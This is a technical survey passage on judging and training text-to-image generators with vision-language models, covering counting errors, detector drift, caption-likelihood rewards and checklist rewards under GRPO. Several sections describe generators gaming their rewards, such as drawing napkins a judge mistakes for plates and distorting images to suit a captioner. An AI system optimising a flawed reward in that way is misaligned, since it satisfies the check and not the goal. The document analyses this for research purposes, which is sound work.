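Several studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that vision-language models count poorly. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that even the best model it tested was only modestly accurate, and that models had particular trouble with pictures containing several types of object. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues tested seven models under controlled conditions in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025). The results depended heavily on the number, type and arrangement of the objects, and on whether the picture contained distracting objects.

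*CountVideoBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models counted reliably when a picture contained only one type of simple shape. In its own tests on video, with up to fifty objects, models did not count reliably. Counting three cups on a table should be easier than these tests suggest because the numbers are small, though a prompt with three cups, one plate and a table also mixes types of object.

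The studies disagree somewhat about the cause of counting errors. *CountVideoBench* attributes them to the image encoders, which learned from pictures and captions that contain almost no information about number, similar to the argument about CLIP's training. Alghisi and colleagues trace the errors to the last step, where the model turns its internal representation into an answer. Retraining only the output layer improved accuracy by up to 21%, which would be hard to explain if the encoder had already lost the number. Both explanations could be right, since the encoder may limit accuracy on large or crowded counts while the output layer causes some of the errors on simpler ones.

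Models also often recall a typical number instead of counting. *CounterCount* (2026) tested this with pairs of pictures, one showing something with its usual number of ears, wheels or legs and the other with a different number. Models were 91.6% accurate on the usual pictures and 49.5% accurate on the altered ones, while people did well on both. Models gave exactly the usual number in over three-quarters of their errors on altered pictures, which amounts to more than a third of all altered pictures.

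*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) cites a study in which two of the strongest models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also relied on memorized patterns. Newer models may do better, but the *CounterCount* results show that the problem persisted as of May 2026.

Because of this bias, the judge may count four legs on a generated horse that has three or five. It may then penalize a correct picture when the prompt asked for three legs, or miss the fault when the prompt asked for an ordinary horse and the picture shows five. High accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that the judge will avoid these errors, and generated pictures are more likely than photographs to contain extra legs.

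### GenEval's ageing detector

GenEval's pipeline, including its object detector, has not changed since 2023, but the pictures it is used to score have. Its strict confidence threshold for counting can exclude a cup in a newer picture if the cup's shape or lighting is unlike the detector's training data. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) note in *DynEval* that detectors often fail on artistic styles that were rare or absent in their training data.

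Researchers call this benchmark drift. Kamath and colleagues released GenEval 2 in 2025 to address it, replacing the detector's all-or-nothing checks with Soft-TIFA. The original GenEval is still used. For example, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports results from its official detector.

Mun and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the drift may be. They gave GPT-5.5 the 227 EPIC pictures that GenEval had failed, and it accepted 190 of them, or 84%:

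| Type of prompt | Failed by GenEval | Accepted by GPT-5.5 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours of two objects | 90 | 75 | 83% |
| Colour of one object | 41 | 29 | 71% |
| Counting | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| Position | 36 | 32 | 89% |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Single object | 3 | 3 | 100% |

GenEval failed 22.5% of the pictures for prompts with two coloured objects. If all 75 of the failed pictures that GPT-5.5 accepted were in fact correct, the true failure rate was under 4%. GenEval's failure rates for other recent generators, such as 39% for GPT-Image-1 on the same type of prompt, may therefore also be too high.

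The audit covers only pictures that GenEval failed, so the 84% is not GenEval's overall error rate and does not show how many faulty pictures GenEval passed. EPIC also returns a picture as soon as the picture passes EPIC's own checks, so a GenEval failure is more likely to be a detector error than it would be for an ordinary picture. GPT-5.5 is another vision-language model and may itself pass too many pictures.

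Some of the disputed pictures are also ambiguous. For the prompt "a photo of a white toilet and a red apple", GenEval reported a pink apple, while GPT-5.5 classified it as red. A better detector would not settle the boundary between red and pink. Disagreements about whether an object is present are clearer evidence of drift. For one prompt that asked only for a backpack, GenEval detected no backpack in the picture, but GPT-5.5 did.

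### Agreement with people by type of concept

A score that works well for colour may work badly for position. The comparison by Kasaei and colleagues covers eight types of concept, with an average of 300 pictures each. The table gives the highest Spearman correlation with human ratings among five question-based scores and among three preference scores (PickScore, HPS and ImageReward):

| Concept | Best question-based score | Best preference score |
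|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.772 | ImageReward, 0.580 |
| Texture | DA Score, 0.711 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| Shape | DA Score, 0.463 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Position in the picture | VQAScore, 0.533 | HPS, 0.410 |
| Position in depth | DSG, 0.427 | HPS, 0.416 |
| Other relations, such as holding | VQAScore, 0.495 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Number | TIFA, 0.526 | ImageReward, 0.484 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore, 0.638 | ImageReward, 0.424 |

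DA Score tests whether each object has its attributes. Question-based scores are clearly better for colour, position in the picture and complex prompts. The other gaps are small enough to be partly due to chance, and the comparison slightly favours question-based scores because it takes the best of five of them but the best of only three others. Even the best scores reach only about 0.4 to 0.55 for shape, relations, position and number.

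Combining several of these scores might work better. When Kasaei and colleagues used all 12 scores together to predict human ratings, both question-based and preference scores contributed, and which scores were most useful depended on the type of concept.

The judge models in that comparison are old. Chen and colleagues tested newer ones, and gave each model both separate questions and one question about the whole prompt. These are the correlations with human ratings of 800 pictures:

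| Model | Separate questions | One question about the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.579 | 0.606 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.587 | 0.543 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 0.607 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.603 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.658 | 0.746 |

The whole-prompt question did better with four of the five models. This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because each row uses the same model for both methods, but the methods still differ in their questions and scoring. Each model wrote its own separate questions, and the score counted only whether its answers were right. The whole-prompt score used the probability of "yes", which carries more information. The pictures also came from older generators and short prompts, for which one question may be enough.

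Qwen3-VL-32B has the highest correlation in both columns, yet it missed about half the faults in the *Arena-T2I Hard* test. These results are compatible. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 when the plate is there and 0.70 when the plate is missing. A checklist counts both answers as "yes" and misses the fault, but the probabilities still rank the pictures correctly. A yes-bias therefore harms yes/no answers more than probabilities. Even with yes/no answers, a judge that catches only half the faults will usually score a picture with ten faults lower than one with two.

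Two projects from 2026 train specialized evaluators instead. One, DynEval, is a pair of small models that write questions about a picture and answer them. Marjit and colleagues report that its scores agree with human judgments better overall than those of existing evaluators across 11 benchmarks. DynEval learned from the answers of a larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, not from human ratings. This makes training data cheap, but the small models can learn the large one's mistakes.

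*VIEScore2* (Du, Ku et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, partly on human annotations, to score pictures and mark their defects. The trained model's overall scores correlated with people's at 0.601, compared with 0.491 for Gemini 3 Flash. The test covers visual quality as well as faithfulness, and edited pictures as well as new ones, so the result does not contradict Gemini's 93% agreement on checklist questions. It suggests that a model can answer narrow questions well and still be mediocre at judging the whole picture.

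General models were also poor at locating defects. On one of six test sets, the squares Gemini 3 Flash marked had an average overlap of 0.047 with those people marked, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.167 and the trained evaluator 0.299. People's markings may be imprecise too, but a model that cannot locate a defect may be basing its answer on a general impression of the image.

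### Why good average accuracy may not be enough for training

Imperfect judges can rank generators well. Consider again a judge that accepts 97% of correct details and wrongly accepts 17% of faulty ones. If a generator gets a share $q$ of the details right, its average score is

$$0.97q + 0.17(1-q) = 0.17 + 0.80q$$

A generator with 60% of its details right scores 0.65, and one with 90% right scores 0.89. The gap between them is 0.24 instead of 0.30, but the order is correct. Random errors average out over the thousands of questions in a benchmark. The ranking becomes unreliable mainly when the error rates differ between generators, as they may when one generator's style is unlike the images a detector was trained on.

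Ranking a handful of generators is also not very demanding. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to write 20 prompts and score the resulting pictures, and their rankings of eight generators closely matched those from three established benchmarks.

Training is different because it changes the pictures in response to the judge's answers. Suppose a GRPO group contains 24 pictures, the number used in *Arena-T2I Hard*, and none has a plate. If the judge wrongly detects a plate in 17% of them, about four get a higher reward. With everything else equal, each of these four has an advantage of about 2.2 and each of the other 20 has one of about −0.45, so the update depends only on the judge's errors.

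If those errors are random, they push training in a different direction each time and mostly cancel out. This fits the finding that reversing a random 10% of comparisons did little harm to Pref-GRPO. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if the judge usually mistakes a round blue napkin for a plate, each group where this happens makes the model more likely to draw napkins.

The drift penalty does not prevent this. For a reward $r$ and a penalty with weight $\beta$, the best possible generator makes pictures with probability

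$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

Suppose 98% of the original generator's pictures lack a plate and score 6/9, 1% have a blue plate, and 1% have a napkin that the judge always mistakes for a blue plate. Pictures with a plate or napkin score 9/9. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula multiplies their weight by about 786 relative to the rest. After training, about 47% of the pictures have a plate, 47% have a napkin and 6% have neither. The judge's accuracy on "is there a plate?" falls from 99% to 53%, although the judge has not changed.

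Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves toward it, and generators have learned to exploit checkers' errors. A checker's accuracy measured before training therefore gives little assurance about the pictures made afterwards. A better test would be to have people check high-reward pictures from the trained generator and report the results separately for each type of concept.

Comparing a judge model's answers with a second model's is a cheaper check. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* scores one of its benchmarks separately with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, which can expose errors that only one of them makes. The comparison misses errors that both make, such as taking a napkin for a plate or counting four legs on a five-legged horse.

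## Rewarding an image by how well a captioning model recovers its prompt

A captioning model, or captioner, is a vision-language model that describes pictures in words. Developers can turn one into a reward in two ways, neither of which needs a decomposer or a list of questions. In the first, the captioner describes the generated picture and another program compares the description with the prompt. In the second, a program uses the captioner only to compute the probability that it would produce the prompt itself as a description of the picture. This probability, called the caption likelihood, is a single number for the whole picture, but its logarithm is a sum with one term for each word of the prompt, so a plate missing from the picture mostly affects the term for "plate".

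### Writing a caption and comparing it with the prompt

Black and colleagues used the first method in 2023. The vision-language model LLaVA answered the question "what is happening in this image?", and a program compared its short answer with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. BERTScore turns every word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. If $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ are the vectors for the prompt and $d_1, \ldots, d_m$ those for the description, all of length 1, the recall version of the score is

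$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; p_i \cdot d_j$$

The scoring method pairs each word in the prompt with the closest word in the description. Prompt content missing from the description lowers the score, while extra content in the description has little effect.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The pictures came to match the prompts much better, and the improvement carried over to new animals and new activities, such as taking an exam. The original generator had never succeeded on some prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", and improved on them only because it learned from the other prompts. Training on such a prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because no picture would have matched it and earned a higher reward.

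Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not explicitly favour that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Animals doing human activities may appear more often in drawings than in photographs, so the generator's original training would favour a cartoon. Or LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, in which case the generator was partly learning to make pictures that suit LLaVA.

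Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, used a similar reward for generators that need only two denoising steps. Florence-2, a captioning model, described each picture in detail, and BERTScore compared the description with the prompt. This reward has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the picture either changes a word of the caption or does nothing. So they trained a second network, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to predict which of two pictures would score higher, and used that network's gradient to train the generator. They kept updating the second network as the generator's pictures changed. But they evaluated the results with the same captioner and comparison they had used in training, so a higher score could mean that the pictures were more faithful to their prompts or just easier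 for Florence-2 to describe.

A more basic problem is that captions are incomplete. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoMat* that captions tend to omit key concepts and mention unwanted ones, and that the text encoder loses further information when comparing the caption with the prompt. For example, a captioner might describe both a picture with three red cups and a picture with two as "cups and a plate on a table", so both would get the same reward.

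### Computing the probability of the prompt

CoMat, the training method that Jiang and colleagues propose, avoids both problems by using caption likelihood. A captioner produces a caption one word at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word. A program can therefore feed it the prompt and read off the probability of each word. If the prompt $\mathcal{P}$ has words $w_1, \ldots, w_L$ and the generated picture is $\mathcal{I}$, the loss is

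$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{i2t}} = -\log p(\mathcal{P} \mid \mathcal{I}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(w_i \mid \mathcal{I}, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the caption likelihood. The main experiments used a version of BLIP trained to caption photographs from the standard COCO dataset. BLIP's weights stay fixed while the generator trains. The loss varies smoothly with the picture, so CoMat passes its gradient back into the generator through 5 of the 50 denoising steps.

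The table shows how this might work for "three red cups and a blue plate on a wooden table". The probabilities are invented, and the table leaves out the short words.

| Word | Correct picture | Picture without the plate | No picture, only the earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cups | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| blue | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| plate | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
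| wooden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| table | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Without the plate, the term for "plate" rises by $\log(0.70/0.02)$, or about 3.6, and the term for "blue" rises by about 2.1. This raises the loss by about 5.6, and its gradient pushes the picture toward changes that make these two words more likely.

Word order also matters. The probability of "red" after "three" should depend on the colour of the cups, and the probability of "blue" after "three red cups and a" should depend on the colour of the other object. A picture with the colours swapped can get a lower caption likelihood even though it contains every object and colour in the prompt, but only if the captioner can tell which object has which colour.

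### Words the captioner can guess

The last row of the table shows a weakness of this reward. After "on a wooden", the word "table" is likely whatever the picture shows. If a picture has the cups and plate against a plain background, and the captioner falls back on its text-only guesses for the last two words, the loss rises by only about 0.7, an eighth of the rise for the missing plate. Long prompts probably make this worse, because once a prompt has mentioned a plate, the captioner can often predict later mentions from the text.

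*MASS* (2025), a paper on matching pictures with captions, traces the problem to how captioners learn. They have to write plausible sentences as well as accurate ones, so a word that often followed the earlier words in training gets a high probability even if it doesn't fit the picture. The paper's correction subtracts the log-probability of the text alone. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$, the result is the pointwise mutual information:

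$$\mathrm{PMI}(c; x) = \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c)$$

In the example, a correct "table" now adds only $\log(0.95/0.80)$, or 0.17, to the score, while a correct "plate" adds $\log(0.70/0.10)$, or 1.95.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, had already tested an adjustable version of this correction. Their score is

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c)^{\alpha}}$$

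where $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary caption likelihood and $\alpha = 1$ the full correction. To estimate $p(c)$, they gave the captioner one to three pictures of random noise in place of the real one.

On ARO's attribute test, where a model chooses between two captions, BLIP picked the right one 80.7% of the time when given only noise pictures, compared with 62% for CLIP with the real pictures. This confirms that a model can often choose correctly on that test by preferring the more plausible sentence. With the real pictures, BLIP's caption likelihood was right 95.3% of the time, and the full correction lowered this to 87.9%.

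Winoground is a stricter test, because each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. Using LLaVA-1.5 as the captioner, Lin and colleagues obtained these percentages:

| Score | Right caption for both pictures | Right picture for both captions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 31.3 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| Caption likelihood | 36.3 | 37.0 | 24.8 |
| Caption likelihood, fully corrected | 44.3 | 37.0 | 27.5 |

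Caption likelihood is far better than CLIPScore at choosing the right picture, the ability that matters most in training. The correction doesn't change that column because both pictures are scored against the same caption, so $p(c)$ is the same for both.

*Read It Back* (2026), which uses caption likelihood as a reward, points out that the same thing happens in group-based training. Every picture in a GRPO group shares one prompt, so subtracting $\log p(c)$ shifts all the rewards and their mean by the same amount, and the advantages don't change. The correction has no effect on CoMat's gradient either, since $p(c)$ doesn't depend on the picture. It also doesn't make a guessable word more informative, so in the example the gap between the pictures with and without the table is 0.7 before and after the correction. The correction does matter when developers compare scores across prompts, for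 instance if they keep only pictures above a fixed threshold.

Some direct evidence suggests that errors in a picture lower the probability of the corresponding words in the prompt. In *Read It Back*, a picture with the wrong number of objects mainly lowered the probability of "Two", and replacing a guitar with a chair sharply lowered the probability of "guitar". These results are averages over only four pairs of pictures, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how reliable it is.

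### CoMat's attribute module

Jiang and colleagues traced some attribute-binding errors to cross-attention, the part of the generator that connects words with places in the picture. At each denoising step, it computes how strongly each position draws on each word of the prompt. For a word such as "blue", these strengths form a map of the picture. The researchers found that maps for attribute words often covered the wrong area, and added a module to correct them:

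1. A program called spaCy parses the prompt and finds each noun and its attributes, such as "plate" with "blue". A fixed list removes nouns that have no clear outline, such as "atmosphere", "sunlight" and "morning".
2. Grounded-SAM, a segmentation model, marks the region that each object occupies. It receives only the noun. If it had to find a "blue plate" and the generator had drawn a red one, it might find nothing.
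3. An extra loss pushes the maps for "blue" and "plate" into the plate's region and out of the rest of the picture.

The loss has two parts. For the first, let $s_k$ be the share of word $k$'s total attention that falls inside its object's region. With $N$ objects and a weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one in the language correction), the terms for the inside and outside of the region add up to

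$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k \in \text{object } i}(1 - 2s_k)$$

If 30% of the attention for "blue" falls on the plate, the word contributes $0.4\alpha/N$. At 90% it contributes $-0.8\alpha/N$. The second part pushes attention to the plate's words up at each position in the plate's region and down at each position elsewhere.

If the plate is missing, its region is empty, and the module discourages every part of the image from drawing on the words "blue" and "plate". Only the caption loss is then left to bring the plate back. The module also can't separate objects with the same name. For "a red cup and a blue cup", Grounded-SAM would be unable to determine which cup should be red.

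### Results on binding and general faithfulness

Jiang and colleagues trained SDXL, an open generator from 2023, on about 20,000 prompts. They tested it on T2I-CompBench, the benchmark that introduced the B-VQA binding score:

| Generator | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.588 | 0.469 | 0.530 | 0.213 | 0.324 |
| CoMat without the attribute module | 0.746 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.232 | 0.366 |
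| Full CoMat | 0.783 | 0.533 | 0.647 | 0.243 | 0.368 |

Caption likelihood accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in colour binding and just over half of the gain in shape. This is somewhat surprising because the attribute module is the part designed for binding. Spatial relations improved much less, and the table has no column for counting.

The binding gains are probably overstated, for two reasons. First, B-VQA uses a BLIP model to answer its questions, so BLIP models both trained the generator and scored its colours, shapes and textures. The two models were trained for different tasks, but they share their original training and may share mistakes. If both tend to label a purple cup as red, for example, training on one would raise the score from the other. Second, the training prompts included T2I-CompBench's training set, which has different prompts from the test set but of the same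 kind.

SDXL gained less on two benchmarks that didn't supply training prompts. Its TIFA score rose from 85.9 to 87.5, so it failed about 11% fewer questions. Its score on DPG-Bench, which has long, detailed prompts, rose from 74.65 to 77.13. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and weaker generator, gained far more, rising from 78.4 to 85.8 on TIFA and from 63.18 to 73.32 on DPG-Bench. SDXL therefore gained less on TIFA than on binding partly because it already did well on TIFA, whose questions also cover much besides binding.

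The researchers also had five people compare SDXL with CoMat's version of it on 100 prompts. The raters found CoMat's pictures much more faithful to the prompts and no worse in quality. This test is small, but it is the only one of these that doesn't depend on a vision-language model.

### Which captioner works best

The largest captioner gave the smallest improvement. Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with GIT, another captioner of about BLIP's size, and with LLaVA, which is about 15 times as large. To see why the results differed, they also measured each captioner's sensitivity to errors. They took 200 pictures and spoiled each correct caption $\mathcal{P}$ by swapping two attributes, swapping the subject and object of a relation, or changing singular to plural or back. If $\mathcal{P}'$ is the spoiled caption, the sensitivity is

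$$S = \frac{\log p(\mathcal{P} \mid \mathcal{I}) - \log p(\mathcal{P}' \mid \mathcal{I})}{\left|\log p(\mathcal{P} \mid \mathcal{I})\right|}$$

| Captioner | Parameters | Sensitivity | Colour | Texture | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 469 million | 0.199 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.243 |
| GIT | 394 million | 0.173 | 0.692 | 0.597 | 0.240 |
| LLaVA | 7.2 billion | 0.148 | 0.634 | 0.552 | 0.196 |
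| None (original SDXL) | – | – | 0.588 | 0.530 | 0.213 |

The three captioners rank in the same order on sensitivity and on improvement, which would happen by chance one time in six. BLIP also has an advantage on colour and texture because another BLIP model scores them. With LLaVA, spatial relations became slightly worse than in the original generator.

The sensitivity test has the same flaw that Lin and colleagues found in ARO, because a captioner can score well by favoring the more natural sentence. The quantity part tests only whether a captioner can distinguish one object from several, not whether it can distinguish two cups from three.

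### How the generator exploited the captioner

Training on caption likelihood alone damaged the images. Jiang and colleagues show misshapen envelopes and swans generated from prompts such as "a black swan and a white lake". The captioner still recognized the swan, and the loss did not measure whether its neck looked right.

They measured the damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector. If the vectors of the real pictures have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated pictures have $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$, then

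$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, measured against 10,000 COCO pictures:

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| Original generator | 16.69 |
| CoMat without safeguards | 19.02 |
| With a discriminator that learned from real pictures | 17.99 |
| With a discriminator that learned from the original generator's pictures | 16.69 |
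| The same discriminator, with real pictures mixed into training | 15.43 |

The first safeguard is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the original generator's pictures from those of the generator in training. Let $D$ be the probability it gives to a picture being from the original generator, $z$ an original picture and $z'$ a new one, both in the generator's compressed representation. The discriminator tries to maximize, and the generator to minimize,

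$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \log D(z) + \log\left(1 - D(z')\right)$$

If the discriminator easily recognizes a new picture and gives it $D(z') = 0.1$, the second term is −0.11. If it can only guess, the term is −0.69. Training therefore pushes the generator to make pictures that look as natural as the original generator's. As Jiang and colleagues had expected, real pictures worked less well as the standard, because the original generator's pictures already differ so much from them that matching real pictures is a hard task.

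The successful discriminator started from Stable Diffusion's denoising network. One built on DINO, a general image-recognition network, raised the FID to 23.86, which is worse than having no safeguard.

The second safeguard adds noise to a real COCO picture and has the generator remove it. The caption loss then compares the result with the picture's real caption. Much of the real picture survives the noise, so the generator can lower the loss more easily by restoring a natural picture that fits the caption than by distorting the picture to suit the captioner.

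The final FID of 15.43 is better than the original generator's, but it doesn't show that CoMat improved the pictures in general. The real pictures used in training and the pictures used to measure FID both came from COCO, so some of the improvement probably reflects a closer resemblance to COCO photographs. The discriminator's result is more convincing because it brought the FID back to 16.69 without using any real pictures.

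### Caption likelihood in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses caption likelihood again, with much stronger captioners. In *PromptEcho*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) give a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B the image and the instruction "Describe this image in detail." The reward is the average log-probability the model assigns to the prompt's tokens. They describe this as the first use of such a loss as a reward in reinforcement learning for image generation. CoMat used nearly the same quantity two years earlier, but trained directly on its gradient instead of using reinforcement learning.

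The training prompts were about 100,000 detailed captions that Qwen3-VL-32B itself wrote for real pictures. This was deliberate, because a captioner gives low probabilities to text in an unfamiliar style, even when the text is accurate. A similar mismatch could partly explain why LLaVA, which tends to write long answers, did poorly with CoMat's short prompts.

The researchers also tested the obvious alternative of asking the same model to rate how well the picture matches the prompt. These are the GenEval results for Z-Image, an open generator:

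| Reward | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Score written by Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Caption likelihood from Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Liu and colleagues explain that the model often wrote the same score for every picture in a group, which left nothing to learn from. Probabilities almost always differ at least slightly. The evidence is stronger than CoMat's because GenEval's detector was not used in training and its short template prompts are very different from the training captions. A second generator, QwenImage-2512, also improved, from 0.56 to 0.68 on counting and from 0.64 to 0.70 on binding. A smaller captioner, Qwen3-VL-8B, helped less, and Z-Image's overall score reached only 0.77 with it.

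The same reward can target text written in the image. For a generator of shopping posters, the researchers instead asked the captioning model to transcribe the text in the picture, and used the intended text as the label. The share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%, as measured with another Qwen model.

On long prompts, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the trained Z-Image to the original in 61.5% of direct comparisons and the original in 34.7%. It was instructed to ignore looks and realism, so this test could not have revealed damage like CoMat's misshapen swans.

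Other projects still use a vision-language model but don't score images by the probability of the prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, from the same research group as the language-prior correction, computes VQAScore in the same way as caption likelihood, but for the answer "yes" instead of the prompt, so guessable words in the prompt no longer add their own terms to the score. *ReasonGen-R1* (2025), a method for generators that write out their reasoning before drawing, uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether the picture is consistent with the prompt and applies the resulting reward to both the reasoning and the picture.

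The *PromptEcho* experiment doesn't show whether caption likelihood is better than these alternatives, because it didn't include the probability of "yes". That probability varies as smoothly as the probability of a caption, whereas a written score often produces ties.

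## Training image generators on question checklists

Since 2025, several groups have trained generators on rewards based on checking each concept separately. Most of these runs raised faithfulness scores. The evidence is strongest where the test used a different kind of checker from the reward, and very little of it comes from human evaluation.

### One training step

*Arena-T2I Hard* describes the whole procedure for a checklist reward:

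1. Before training, the decomposer writes the questions for every prompt once, and a program stores them. Gemini 3 Pro did this for 10,000 prompts. It returned no usable questions for 154 of them, which the researchers dropped.
2. In each round, the generator makes 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 pictures.
3. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, receives a picture, its prompt and all its questions, and returns a list of answers.
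4. A program fails every question whose parent failed. The reward is the fraction of questions passed.
5. The program turns the 24 rewards for each prompt into GRPO advantages.
6. An update changes the probability of each picture's denoising steps according to its advantage.

At 18.5 questions per prompt, one round needs about 21,000 answers. Sending all the questions about a picture together means the judge is called only 1,152 times. The researchers found that this gave the same answer as separate calls for 93.8% of questions. Judging still takes a lot of computing power. A typical set-up ran 40 copies of the judge, each on its own graphics processor, while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium used only eight.

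To save time, the generator also makes its training pictures in 10 denoising steps instead of the 40 used in testing. The judge therefore scores rougher pictures than a user would see, and it may mark small details as wrong that the full process would have rendered correctly.

For the last step, the program needs the probability of each denoising step. Let $a$ be the change that one step made to the picture, $v_\theta \Delta t$ the change that the network predicted, and $\sigma$ the strength of the added noise. Liu and colleagues give the log-probability as

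$$\log p_\theta(a) = -\frac{\lVert a - v_\theta \Delta t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2 \Delta t} + \text{constant}$$

Making a step more likely therefore means moving the network's prediction towards the change that the step made. If $\rho$ is the step's new probability divided by its old one, training maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

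where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. For a picture with a positive advantage, raising $\rho$ above $1+\varepsilon$ gains nothing more. The limit can be very tight. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, so an update gains nothing from making a step more than 0.01% likelier.

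### A group of four pictures

Suppose a generator makes four pictures for "three red cups and a blue plate on a wooden table", and the judge answers the nine questions listed earlier for each picture. The table compares the fraction of questions passed with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for a picture that passes all nine and 0 otherwise.

| Picture | Questions failed | Fraction passed | Advantage from the fraction | Advantage from all-or-nothing |
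|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | none | 9/9 | +1.15 | +1.73 |
| Two cups instead of three | number of cups | 8/9 | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| Plastic table | material of the table | 8/9 | +0.23 | −0.58 |
| No plate | the plate, its colour, its position | 6/9 | −1.61 | −0.58 |

With the fraction as the reward, training makes the picture with two cups slightly more likely, although its count is wrong. To see why, let $y_{iq}$ be 1 if picture $i$ passes question $q$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar{y}_q$ the share of the group that passes it, $n$ the number of questions and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage is then a sum over questions:

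$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{1}{n\,\sigma_r}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(y_{iq} - \bar{y}_q\right)$$

The picture with two cups loses 0.75 for the count. It gains 0.25 on each of four questions, one about the table's material and three about the plate, because one other picture failed each of these. The total is +0.25, and dividing by $9 \times 0.121$ gives +0.23.

The dependency rule causes the positive sign. If the missing plate counted as only one failed question, the fourth picture would also score 8/9, and the fraction would give the same advantages as the all-or-nothing reward. An object with many dependent questions can therefore change how training treats an unrelated error in another picture.

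Under this formula, a question also affects the update only if some pictures in the group pass it and others fail. All four pictures here have red cups, so the question about the cups' colour has no effect. For the same reason, a single error does not necessarily count for less on a long checklist. If half the pictures in a group fail one question and all the pictures get the same results on the others, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the list has nine or ninety questions.

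The all-or-nothing reward never favours a picture with a known error when the group also contains a perfect one. But it gives the same score for a missing plate as for a plastic table, and it gives no signal when no picture is perfect. If the first picture also had two cups, the fractional reward would still give advantages of +0.58 to the three pictures with a plate and −1.73 to the one without.

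Few pictures pass every question on a long checklist. In the judge test from *Arena-T2I Hard*, pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium passed 70% of their questions, with about 18 questions per picture. If the answers were independent, only about one picture in 600 would pass all 18, and a group of 24 would contain such a picture about 4% of the time. Errors cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but the generator would still learn nothing from an all-or-nothing reward in most groups.

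Liu and colleagues describe VGPO, which adds a term based on the rewards' absolute values so that the training signal doesn't vanish when all the pictures for a prompt score about the same. SuperFlow instead makes more pictures for prompts whose rewards vary widely and fewer for the rest. This saves computing time, but if every picture for a prompt lacks the plate, that prompt could get even fewer attempts and so fewer chances to produce a picture that has it.

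### Generators that use only two denoising steps

This kind of training works badly for very fast generators. Jia and colleagues explain that a two-step generator adds noise only once during generation, so pictures that start from the same noise vary little. The second step is deterministic, so it has no probability for an update to raise or lower. A small change halfway through can also drastically alter the final picture and its reward.

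Their method, LaSRO, avoids step probabilities by following the gradient of a second network, which learns from ranked pairs of pictures. The method suits a check on attribute binding or a whole checklist, as well as the caption reward described earlier. The four pictures above would supply five ranked pairs, since only the two that scored 8/9 tie.

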